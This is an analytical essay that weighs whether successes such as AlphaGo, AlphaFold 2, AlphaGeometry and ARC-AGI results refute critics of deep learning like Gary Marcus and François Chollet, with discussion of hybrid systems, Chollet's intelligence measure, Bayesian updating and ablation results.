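In 2022, Marcus wrote that any system using both symbols and neural networks is a hybrid, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". A network that taught itself to manipulate symbols would therefore be a hybrid. If using tree search, proof checkers, code tools or training data made by symbolic programs also makes a system a hybrid, then nearly every leading AI system is one. The claim that hybrids are winning would then mean little, because there would be almost no other leading systems to compare them with.

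A commenter on Hacker News accused Marcus of retreating from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to the much weaker claim that language models should be able to run code. Another replied with a 2018 passage in which Marcus called deep learning "one tool among many" and said there was no need to abandon it. The second commenter is right about the history but doesn't say what would prove Marcus wrong.

Other researchers use the term "neurosymbolic" more narrowly. D'Avila Garcez (2025) presents neurosymbolic AI as an alternative to adding computing power and to prompting models to reason step by step, so he would presumably not count a reasoning model just because it works through a problem at length. A 2025 seminar of 34 experts, titled *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, was about joining deep learning to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relationships between them. Asim Munawar of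 IBM told Communications of the ACM that systems with distinct neural and symbolic parts are "not the right approach." By his standard, AlphaGeometry and o3 with Python are poor examples for the field to follow.

The hybrid view becomes testable when its proponents name something a network can't do alone. Marcus did this in 2022, when he said that deep learning on its own was the wrong tool for reasoning and compositionality (building the meaning of a whole from its parts). He noted that Minerva, a Google language model trained for mathematics, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He thought current networks neither started with the machinery for manipulating symbols nor reliably acquired it.

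If a network reasoned reliably through new problems without code tools or a proof checker, Marcus's claim about the limits of deep learning would fail, even if he called the network a learned hybrid. The 2025 olympiad results are evidence against his claim, though six problems can't establish reliability. Marcus might reply that symbolic software helped train those models. In his 2025 essay, he says that most modern models seem to learn partly from the outputs of symbolic rules, but admits that companies disclose few details.

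Direct comparisons between hybrids and pure networks can also produce evidence against the hybrid view. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a comparison from Tufts University in which a hybrid succeeded 95% of the time on a task, compared with 34% for pure networks. Because the networks could have won, this result is stronger evidence than another system that fits the hybrid label. But it covers only one task, and newer networks might close the gap. The equivalent test for the systems that first broke the barriers is to remove the network or the symbolic part and measure how performance changes.

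## The view that a narrow success says little about general ability

Some critics think that playing Go well is not a sign of any wider ability. Their argument applies equally to a pure network, a hybrid and a program written entirely by hand, so dividing the credit between AlphaGo's network and its search would not show whether they are right.

François Chollet, the machine learning researcher whom Marcus quoted on code interpreters, develops this argument in detail in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that people find skill at chess impressive because a person has to learn it, and the ability they used to learn it would have let them learn many other things. Playing chess well is therefore decent evidence of intelligence in a person, but a machine may have become good at chess in a way that would be useless for anything else.

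Researchers once assumed that a program would need general abilities to master chess. In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that the game involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue won by taking shortcuts that had little to do with human thinking. Chollet says that researchers learned how to build a chess program, but that neither the program nor this knowledge was useful beyond similar board games.

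### Two ways to buy skill

According to Chollet, developers can increase a system's skill at a task without making it any better at handling new tasks. One way is to build in their own knowledge of the task, in which case the system's performance reflects their intelligence rather than its own.

The other is to supply enormous amounts of training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations and the right action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and copies its action. With enough entries, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, while barely generalizing. Chollet thought that the deep learning models of 2019 were conceptually similar to such a table. He accepted that later methods might generalize better, but said that beating humans at another game could not show that they did.

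His main real example is OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the team video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

This matters when people treat the Dota victory as progress toward a system that could cope with tasks its developers hadn't planned for, though not to someone who only wants a good Dota player.

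### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system gains new skills. In simplified form, his measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The full version also weights each task by how much people value it, and each possible course of training by its probability. The four terms mean the following:

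- Skill is how well the system performs on new situations in the task once training is over.
- Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that did perfectly in training would also do well enough in the test, and it rises as a good solution needs more that neither this program nor the untrained system contains.
- Priors are the share of a good solution that the system already contains before training.
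- Experience is the relevant, new information that the system receives in training, measured on the same scale as priors.

Chollet quantifies these terms using the length of the shortest computer program that would do a job. Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game, each wins 80% of its test games, and the generalization difficulty is 0.2 for both. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. System A's designers built in 600 of those bits, and A then needed 1,400 bits of useful information from practice. System B started with 100 bits and needed 900 from practice. A's total from practice can exceed 1,000 bits because the measure counts a fact each time it comes up until the system has absorbed it, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

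| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill × generalization difficulty | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Result | 0.16 ÷ 2.0 = 0.08 | 0.16 ÷ 1.0 = 0.16 |

The systems play equally well, but B scores twice as high because it needed half as much information to reach that level. The real gap could be wider if A's designers built in what it needed to handle the test games, because A would then have less to generalize and its generalization difficulty would be lower than B's. A program that could play the game before training would score close to zero.

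Marcus's formula listed what a system starts with and what it experiences, and Chollet's measure divides by both. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, which reduced its priors, but the program played millions of games against itself. Only the new and relevant information in those games counts as experience, so the number of games alone doesn't determine the score. Still, learning "from zero" is less impressive on this measure if it takes far more practice.

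Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. Someone who wants to know whether a network can do a particular job may not care how efficiently it learned.

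### The first-step fallacy

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on one task is a step toward general intelligence. She notes that people described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as such steps.

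The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes him describing it as the belief that AI researchers have been inching toward their goal since their earliest programs, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle people kept failing to expect was common sense.

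Mitchell also objects to DeepMind's description of Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", asking for whom it is challenging. Go is hard for people, but they easily play charades, an example she takes from Marcus, which requires acting, language and an understanding of what others are thinking. In 2021, she considered these abilities far beyond any AI.

The fallacy is a good reason not to assume that a narrow success is progress toward general ability, but it can't rule out that a particular success is. The monkey analogy works because we already know that climbing trees doesn't lead to the moon. Nobody had comparable knowledge about AI, and GPT-3 now looks like an awkward example, since its successors are among today's leading general models. Judging whether a narrow success is progress requires looking at what made the task possible and whether other tasks share it.

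### What makes Go easy to learn

The 2018 essay *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* argues that Go has every property that makes a task easy for a learning program. The same move always has the same effect, and the set of distinct moves is finite. The board doesn't change while a player thinks. Both players can see everything, the rules are known, and each game starts afresh. A computer can simulate games with little computation and score them easily. (The essay also calls Go "single-agent", although it has two players.) The only hard part, according to the essay, is the huge number of possible moves.

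Mowshowitz had listed several of these features in 2017, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed a similar view. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, a December 2018 excerpt from a VentureBeat article, quotes him calling board games "quite easy in some ways" because it is clear how one position leads to the next. He said the real world was much trickier.

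The essay accepts that self-play and deep learning are more general than Deep Blue's methods and would probably work well beyond Go. But it described Dota 2, which has most but not all of the properties that make Go easier for AI, as "far beyond our grasp right now". OpenAI Five was beating top players by the next year. In Dota, each team sees only part of the map and play continues while players think, so Go's full visibility and turn-taking were evidently not essential. Like Go, Dota is easy to simulate and has a clear winner, which let developers train skilled systems through extensive practice. A success at either game is therefore weak evidence about tasks without these properties, such as running a household, where a robot can't practice for 45,000 years.

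The need for easy practice and reliable scoring is a more precise reason for caution than Hanson's argument that one capable system with one simple tool is little evidence about broad ones. It also predicts where similar methods should work next. Mathematics with a proof checker meets both conditions, so AlphaProof's success with reinforcement learning fits the prediction.

### A test that was meant to resist bought skill

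An old complaint about people who make these arguments, as the writer Pamela McCorduck described it, is that they say "that's not thinking" whenever a computer masters something new. Chollet replies that the complaint confuses a chess program with the intelligence of the researchers who built it. He also proposed a performance that could count as intelligent, since without one his reply could be used to dismiss any success.

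Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three examples of a colored grid and the grid it turns into. The test-taker has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to slide a red shape until it touches a blue one. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. He tried to require only knowledge that people have from infancy, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

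In 2019, Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear to be approachable by "any existing machine learning technique (including Deep Learning)". He also suggested that a program that solved it at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this suggestion highly speculative and warned that ARC might have shortcuts he hadn't foreseen.

### Tiny networks on ARC

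In 2025, some very small purpose-built networks did surprisingly well on the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. The developers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights, claimed a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, then tried the model on hidden puzzles. A summary of that work, *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, gives the scores as 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. The model's hierarchical design made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size.

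*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. TRM keeps track of the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working numbers. It repeatedly updates the working numbers and uses them to revise the answer, for up to 16 rounds. On the public evaluation puzzles, with two tries at each, it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper lists Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.0% and 4.9%, and xAI's Grok 4, the best general model in the comparison, at 66.7% and 16.0%.

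TRM has no tree search or symbolic engine, so it is a better example than AlphaGo of what a network can do alone. But Jolicoeur-Martineau did help it by making 1,000 variants of each puzzle, swapping colors and rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids. This builds in the knowledge that these changes don't affect the underlying rule. The system also answers 1,000 variants of each test puzzle and submits the most common answer.

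In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) measured how much voting and repeated revision contributed to TRM's performance. They tested a copy of the model released by ARC Prize on 400 public puzzles. It solved 40% with voting and 29.25% with a single attempt. It had already reached 38.25% after the first round of revision, so the repeated reasoning added little when the trained model was used.

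In their most striking result, Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identity code that TRM receives for each puzzle with a blank or random one, and the score fell to zero although the grids were unchanged. They suggest that the code works as a key that retrieves a small program for that puzzle, and they compare the system to a "neural hash map". That is close to the lookup table Chollet had warned about, though they inferred it from TRM's behavior and did not examine its internal workings. They also point out that TRM wasn't simply remembering answers, but they question whether it could handle a new puzzle that had no code.

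CompressARC is harder to dismiss. According to ARC Prize, this network trains on each puzzle separately, with no earlier training or outside data, yet it solves roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers may have built in useful knowledge, but its score can't come from training on a large dataset.

### General models on ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, explains that a system gets no instructions and has to explore each unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its actions. Chollet proposed a similar improvement in 2019, suggesting that the test let the test-taker experiment and score it by how much feedback it needed.

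In September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's Semi-Private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. By November, the best score with a minimal harness had reached 81.2%, according to Infobae.

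The adapter made a large difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none. But the adapter supplies memory and no knowledge of the games, so this isn't bought skill in Chollet's sense. People taking the test can also remember what they have worked out. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter may give a better comparison with humans.

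ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Comparing action counts is closer to Chollet's measure than comparing plain scores, because actions are how a player gains experience of a new game. But Chollet's measure also takes into account relevant knowledge from before the test, and an action count doesn't show how much of that Astra brought from its training.

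*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt ARC, found that some with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and it treats this as support for Chollet. But the survey compared performance with cost, whereas Chollet's formula measures information. He mentioned computing efficiency only as something that others might add.

### When a narrow network does well on a general test

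*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. TRM makes this objection much stronger because it can solve over 40% of ARC-AGI-1 but can't hold a conversation or write code, so a score at that level doesn't require general ability.

Part of the trouble is that Chollet supported his hopes for an ARC solver with an inference he had rejected for chess. He noted that people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental tasks. But people use the same general ability on the test and on those other tasks, while the ability of a network built for ARC may not apply to anything else. Chollet did acknowledge that nobody had yet shown what an ARC score predicts.

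Chollet's measure of intelligence accounts for narrow success better than his ARC test does, because it defines intelligence relative to a chosen range of tasks. CompressARC might learn to solve ARC puzzles fairly efficiently and have no ability on other tasks. For a general model, an ARC score adds to evidence from many unrelated tasks, so the same percentage can reasonably count as stronger evidence of general ability.

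Chollet also suggested a way to test game-playing systems for general ability. After developers had trained a system on one game, an independent judge would give it related games that the developers had never seen and measure how much practice it needed to reach a set standard. A system trained on Dota might have to learn League of Legends. AlphaZero's results in three games are not such a test, because DeepMind chose the games and the copy trained on chess gained nothing from what another copy had learned about Go.

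## What exactly was claimed to be impossible

The three views disagree partly because they are about different claims. Neither the decades of gloomy forecasts about computer Go nor biologists' even longer struggle with protein structure was a claim about what neural networks can do.

### Forecasts about Go

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, the astrophysicist and Go fan Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. AlphaGo did it in less than twenty. Hut's guess was badly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust long forecasts about AI. But it was a guess about when computers of any kind would win, not whether they could.

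People who built Go programs had more specific doubts about methods. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) wrote in a survey that Go required new methods of problem solving. If anything, AlphaGo supports their claim, since it won by adding deep networks to the search that earlier programs had used.

Writing in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on the Go program Fuego, thought it "extremely difficult—perhaps impossible" for a program to master Go as traditional chess programs play chess, by looking ahead and scoring the positions they reach. They explained that chess has roughly 40 possible moves per turn and a typical game lasts about 50 moves, whereas Go can have more than 250 possible moves per turn over about 350 moves. Scoring a position is also much harder in Go, because a stone's value depends on all the other stones.

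Schaeffer and his colleagues still expected programs to match the best humans eventually, by a different route. In its simplest form, Monte Carlo tree search plays random moves from a position to the end of the game many times and counts the wins, instead of scoring the position. If random play wins 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first move looks better. Schaeffer and his colleagues didn't discuss neural networks, so AlphaGo could not have refuted them on that subject.

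The closest thing to a claim about limits in Go appears in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), which says that constructing a useful evaluation function "was deemed impossible". AlphaGo's network learned to judge positions, so this would be an important claim to have refuted. However, the sentence was written after AlphaGo's victory and doesn't identify anyone who held this view.

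It also appears in a passage about developers who could not find a good way to describe the board with numbers. Programs could already learn an evaluation. According to *Learning to Play*, the program Logistello beat the world champion at Othello 6–0 in 1997 using over a million numbers that a statistical method had tuned. Logistello's evaluation relied on patterns of discs. Nobody had found equally useful patterns for Go, though AlphaGo Zero later learned its own.

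None of these writers claimed that a neural network could not play Go.

### Unsolved problems

Predicting protein structure was an open scientific problem until 2020. Saying that nobody had solved it described past attempts, whereas saying that deep learning could not solve it was a prediction about a method. When AlphaFold 2 succeeded, the first statement stopped being true, but this did not contradict anyone who had only thought the problem was hard.

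Marcus's well-known critique of deep learning is the best place to look for the second kind of statement. It came out in January 2018, before AlphaFold 2, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, and makes no claim about protein structure, olympiad geometry or formal proofs. Marcus even hoped that AI's greatest contributions would come in areas like automated scientific discovery, though he worried that the field might get stuck on easier problems first.

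### Marcus's ten challenges

Marcus (2018) argued that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, and had no natural way to represent hierarchies such as the clauses of a sentence. He also said that it struggled with open-ended inference, was opaque, was hard to combine with existing knowledge, and could not inherently tell causes from correlations. In his view, it also depended on the world staying stable, was easy to fool, and was difficult to engineer with.

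Some of Marcus's evidence came from systems that looked more capable than they were. One program had learned to play the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, but a similar program failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly up or down. In another experiment, sixteen networks answered questions about short passages with an average accuracy of 75%. After researchers inserted a distracting sentence into each passage, accuracy fell to 36%. Marcus thought many of these failures happened because networks did well on inputs similar to their training examples and failed on less similar ones.

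Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". Those nine describe deep learning as of 2018, so a network built in 2024 can't disprove them. Marcus also concluded, without limiting the claim to 2018, that deep learning must be supplemented with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence. If a later network overcame the ten problems, his description of 2018 would still be accurate, but most of his reasons for that conclusion would no longer hold.

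His remarks on common sense come closer to claiming that deep learning cannot do a specific task. He wrote that such problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for", and gave examples that anyone can now put to a chatbot. One asks whether a polyester shirt would work as a salad ingredient, and another whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or the pin. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 cannot answer such questions, so only general models could prove him wrong.

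Marcus said deep learning was likely to work best in highly stable worlds, and he gave Go as an example because its rules never change. AlphaGo is therefore not a counterexample to his paper. He doesn't deserve credit for predicting its success either, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol almost two years before the paper appeared.

Marcus's later claims are even harder to test against a single task. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he predicted that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs, which no result in a game or proof of a theorem could refute. In 2022, he denied having predicted an end to all progress and limited his claim to certain tasks, such as reasoning. AlphaProof comes closest to challenging this narrower claim, but it used a proof checker and tree search alongside deep learning.

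### Four meanings of "deep learning cannot do it"

Suppose someone had said in 2015 that deep learning could not master Go. They might have meant any of the following:

- No system that contains a neural network can master Go.
- No network can master Go without built-in structure, such as a search procedure.
- No general model will ever master Go.
- No network will master Go with as little practice as a person needs and as much flexibility as a person then has.

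A single success refutes the claim about all systems, no matter how narrow the system is or how much help its network had. Even a system whose network contributed nothing would strictly be a counterexample, so few careful critics probably ever meant this claim.

The success of a system with built-in structure can't refute the claim that such structure is necessary. In his paper on AlphaZero, Marcus wrote that without the right initial algorithms, representations and knowledge, "many problems remain out of reach". AlphaGo had a built-in tree search, so its success could not show whether a network needs one. In 2022, Marcus distinguished between networks that can learn to manipulate symbols, given suitable training, and networks that never can. A hybrid gets this ability from its programmers, so its success doesn't show which kind of network it contains.

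Testing the claim requires saying which structure is necessary, because every learning system starts with some structure. Marcus did this once, for Go, when he said he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could remove convolution and get equally good play from a similar amount of training. He made an exception for anything "doing similar work", which leaves some room to argue about the result.

A specialized system's success at a task is weak evidence against the claim that general models can't do it. The success shows that some network can learn the task, or at least part of it, which makes it more plausible that a general model could too. But the specialized system may have had advantages that no general model will get, such as a simulator and training data made for the task.

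Success at Go is even weaker evidence of human-like learning. A person who knows Go can say whether the board has more black stones than white, try to lose territory on purpose, or play on a board of another shape. Marcus pointed out that AlphaGo and its successors could do none of this without retraining. The claim also covers two separate abilities, learning from few examples and applying what was learned to other tasks. A future program might learn Go from a few hundred games and still be unable to do anything else.

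The table gives a verdict on each of the four claims in each of the four cases. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on what language models did after the specialized system succeeded. Later results could also change the other verdicts on general models.

| Claim | Go and chess | Protein structure | Olympiad geometry | Olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system containing a network can do it | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
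| No network can do it without built-in structure | Not tested: AlphaGo and AlphaZero had tree search | Not tested: AlphaFold 2 had geometry built into its network | Not tested: AlphaGeometry had a symbolic engine | Not tested by AlphaProof, which had Lean and tree search; the 2025 language models are evidence against it* |
| No general model will do it | Slightly weakened | Slightly weakened | Slightly weakened, though GPT-4 solved 0 of 30 problems | Slightly weakened by AlphaProof, and much more by the 2025 language models* |
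| No network will do it with human-like data and flexibility | Not refuted: AlphaGo Zero played millions of practice games | Hard to judge: scientists found the shapes by laboratory measurement, so there is no obvious human learner to compare | Not refuted: AlphaGeometry trained on 100 million machine-made theorems | Not refuted: AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems |

### How far one success should move an opinion

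Bayes' rule gives the size of these effects. It calculates how probable a claim is after a success from how probable it was before, and from how likely the success would be if the claim were true or false:

P(claim | success) = P(claim) × P(success | claim) ÷ P(success)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a person gives each claim a probability of 0.5 before a specialist attempts the task. One claim is that no system containing a network can do the task. If that is true, the probability that this specialist succeeds is 0, so the numerator in Bayes' rule is 0.5 × 0 = 0. A success therefore reduces the claim's probability to 0 from any starting value below 1.

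For the claim about general models, suppose the specialist has a 0.6 chance of success if the claim is true and a 0.8 chance if it is false. The second number is higher because a task that general models will eventually master is probably one that suits neural networks. The first is still fairly high because a specialist can get help that a general model can't. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so the claim's new probability is:

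0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43

The success refuted one claim but barely changed the probability of the other. A failure would have changed it more, raising it from 0.5 to about 0.67, because a failure has a probability of 0.4 if that claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A failure would be evidence for the claim because a general model is unlikely to succeed at a task that a network fails even with every advantage.

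Evidence from several successes accumulates, but more slowly than one might expect. If the person treats the four cases as independent evidence, with the same numbers for each, the probability that general models will never master hard tasks of this sort falls to about 0.24. But DeepMind built all four systems and reused many of its ideas, so the cases are not really independent, and the correct probability on these numbers would be somewhat higher.

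A hybrid's success might not change the probability of the claim about built-in structure. If engineers would have built the hybrid and succeeded with it whether or not the symbolic part was necessary, the two likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 0.5.

### Sufficient and necessary

A network is sufficient within a system if it does the task together with the other parts. It is necessary if the system fails without it. AlphaZero shows that a network plus tree search is sufficient for superhuman chess. Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion without a neural network to judge positions, so a network was never necessary to beat him.

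Schaeffer and colleagues report that in 2009 the Go program Fuego beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small 9-by-9 board with no handicap, using random simulations and hardly any knowledge of strategy. So a program didn't need a neural network to beat a top player on that board. On the full 19-by-19 board, the best search programs of 2014 could beat a top professional only with a head start of four stones. AlphaGo added neural networks to this kind of search and beat top professionals without one.

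That is good evidence that AlphaGo needed its networks. It doesn't rule out that search programs could have reached the same level without them, as Schaeffer and his colleagues had expected. It also doesn't prove that the networks could have won alone.

A working hybrid shows only that its parts are sufficient together, which people who credit the network and people who credit the combination both tend to overlook. An ablation can show whether the network mattered, as in a later experiment that replaced AlphaGeometry's network. To show that the network is sufficient alone, researchers have to remove everything else. Even then, a poor result is hard to interpret, because a network trained to guide a search may perform worse alone than one trained from the start without search.

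### What a network can represent and what it can learn

A mathematical result called the universal approximation theorem might seem to settle the matter in deep learning's favor. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, and any margin of error ε greater than zero. The theorem guarantees that some network N, with enough units, satisfies

|f(x) − N(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

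So suitable weights exist for practically any task of turning inputs into outputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find them, or limit how many units or examples the network needs. It also guarantees nothing for inputs outside the region.

Go shows how little it helps to know that a network can represent a function. Every position has a correct value under perfect play, and some enormous network could represent all of those values. That was also true in 2014, when the best programs still played at amateur level. The difficulty was learning a good approximation of the values from the tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁷¹ positions that a program could ever see.

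Marcus accepted in 2018 that deep learning could in principle represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs, but said that whether it could learn one depended on many factors. He had shown the difference between representing and learning a mapping in 1997, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied these correctly, along with some even numbers they had not seen, but failed on every odd number, answering 14, for example, when given 15.

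The right weights existed, since the networks only had to connect each input digit to the matching output digit. But they were trained only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary, so they turned 1111 into 1110. Adding more units or layers didn't help.

This is a fair demonstration that a network can fail to learn a rule it is able to represent. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit. The training examples fit "copy the number" and "copy the number but leave the last digit off" equally well, and the networks learned the second rule, which people would not choose. Different training data or a different design might have led them to learn the first. Marcus acknowledged that convolution solves one class of similar problems but said deep learning still had no general solution.

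### When narrowing a claim is a retreat

After a success, critics often say they had meant something narrower. This can be true, and the best check is what they wrote beforehand. In 2018, Marcus proposed general game playing as a challenge for AI and specified that learning many games separately would not count, because the point was to carry knowledge from one game to another. If he dismisses a later program that learns each game from scratch, he is applying a standard he had already published.

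Marcus had a similar defense when Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that, in his view, a system without symbol manipulation at the start would never have it. He quoted his 2001 book, where he had written that his experiments "surely do not guarantee" that this ability is innate. He had thought a system was unlikely to learn the ability, but he had not ruled it out.

Without an earlier record, it helps to ask whether any result could refute the narrower claim. An experiment could refute "no network can master Go without tree search", even though it is narrower than "no network can master Go". "That isn't real intelligence" can't be tested unless the speaker also names a performance that would count, as Chollet did with ARC.

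In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalled telling his students the year before that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best chess players. He admitted that he and many others "have been proved wrong", while a lot of people were rushing to assure the public that Deep Blue's victory had no bearing on the future of AI.

Critics as a group can seem to have changed their position even when no individual critic has. Smithsonian Magazine describes critics who responded to Deep Blue by calling chess relatively simple and Go the true test. Anyone who said that in 1997 should have been impressed in 2016. But in 1996, during the excitement over an earlier Deep Blue match, The Spokesman-Review quoted the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asking what "the new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. He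 evidently didn't think much of such tests, so he would have had nothing to take back when a computer passed one.

Enthusiasts for deep learning also narrow their claims. Marcus points to a 2015 article in *Nature* by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which called for replacing "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". In 2022, LeCun and Browning presented the need for symbols as common ground. Christopher Manning, an AI professor at Stanford, said he sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position and asked whether the need for symbols had been common ground a decade earlier. The *Nature* sentence reads much more naturally as a proposal to do without symbols, although LeCun could answer that he had only ever opposed hand-written rules, and the words "rule-based" give that answer some support.

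LeCun and Browning also wrote that people had predicted the failure of deep learning before and "it didn't pay to bet against it", so critics should not "mistake hurdles for walls". Marcus replied that past success is a weak guide to the future, and that he expected trouble specifically because networks generalize poorly to situations unlike their training.

A critic's failed predictions are a good reason to doubt their next one, but only if the critic actually made them. Hut's hundred-year prediction counts as a failure, but AlphaFold 2's success doesn't count against Marcus, because he didn't predict in his 2018 paper that such a system would fail.

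## Olympiad geometry: how much the neural network contributed

Olympiad geometry allows an unusually direct test of whether a hybrid system needs its neural network. AlphaGeometry uses its network only to choose extra points to add to a figure, so researchers can replace it with another way of choosing points and count how many problems the system still solves. In one such test, they chose the points at random.

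### Inside AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine has two halves. The deductive database (DD) applies the hand-written geometric rules. The algebraic rules (AR) handle calculations with angles, ratios and distances, which olympiad proofs often need. AR writes each equality as a linear equation such as a − b = c − d, where the letters might stand for the directions of four lines. (For ratios, they stand for the logarithms of lengths.) It then solves the equations together to find every other equality that follows. For example, suppose it has these two:

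a − b = b − c
d − c = a − d

Both b and d must be halfway between a and c, so AR deduces that b = d. DD and AR alternate, each using the other's results, until neither can deduce anything new. According to Trinh and colleagues, this usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

The engine also produced the network's training data. The team generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts that its proof needed. Some proofs relied on points that weren't needed to state the result. For example, the engine used points D and E to prove that the lines HA and BC are perpendicular. The program moved such points out of the problem and into the proof, where they became auxiliary constructions that the network could learn to add.

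After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems, about 9 million of them with auxiliary constructions. None of the 30 test problems was in this data. The network is a language model with 151 million weights, which is small by current standards. The team first trained it from scratch on all the theorems (pretraining), then on only the 9 million with constructions (fine-tuning).

Trinh and colleagues show how the parts take turns using the earlier example of a triangle with two equal sides:

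1. The engine starts with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. It has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal, but it runs out of new facts before it gets there.
2. The language model reads the problem as a line of text and adds a construction: D is the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. With BD = DC, the two halves of the triangle match, so the angle ABD equals the angle ACD.
4. Because D lies on the line BC, these are also the angles at B and C in the original triangle. The engine has reached its goal and the search stops.

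Harder problems need more auxiliary points, and AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO uses three. The model's first suggestion often fails, so the system keeps up to 512 promising sequences of constructions, has the model generate 32 ways to continue each one, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

### What each part added in 2024

The AlphaGeometry team compared the full system with versions that lacked some parts and with older methods:

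| Method | Problems solved (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing complete proofs | 0 |
| DD alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier result | 10 |
| DD + AR | 14 |
| DD + AR with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| DD + AR with human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The team estimated that an average IMO contestant would solve 15.2 of these problems and an average gold medalist 25.9.

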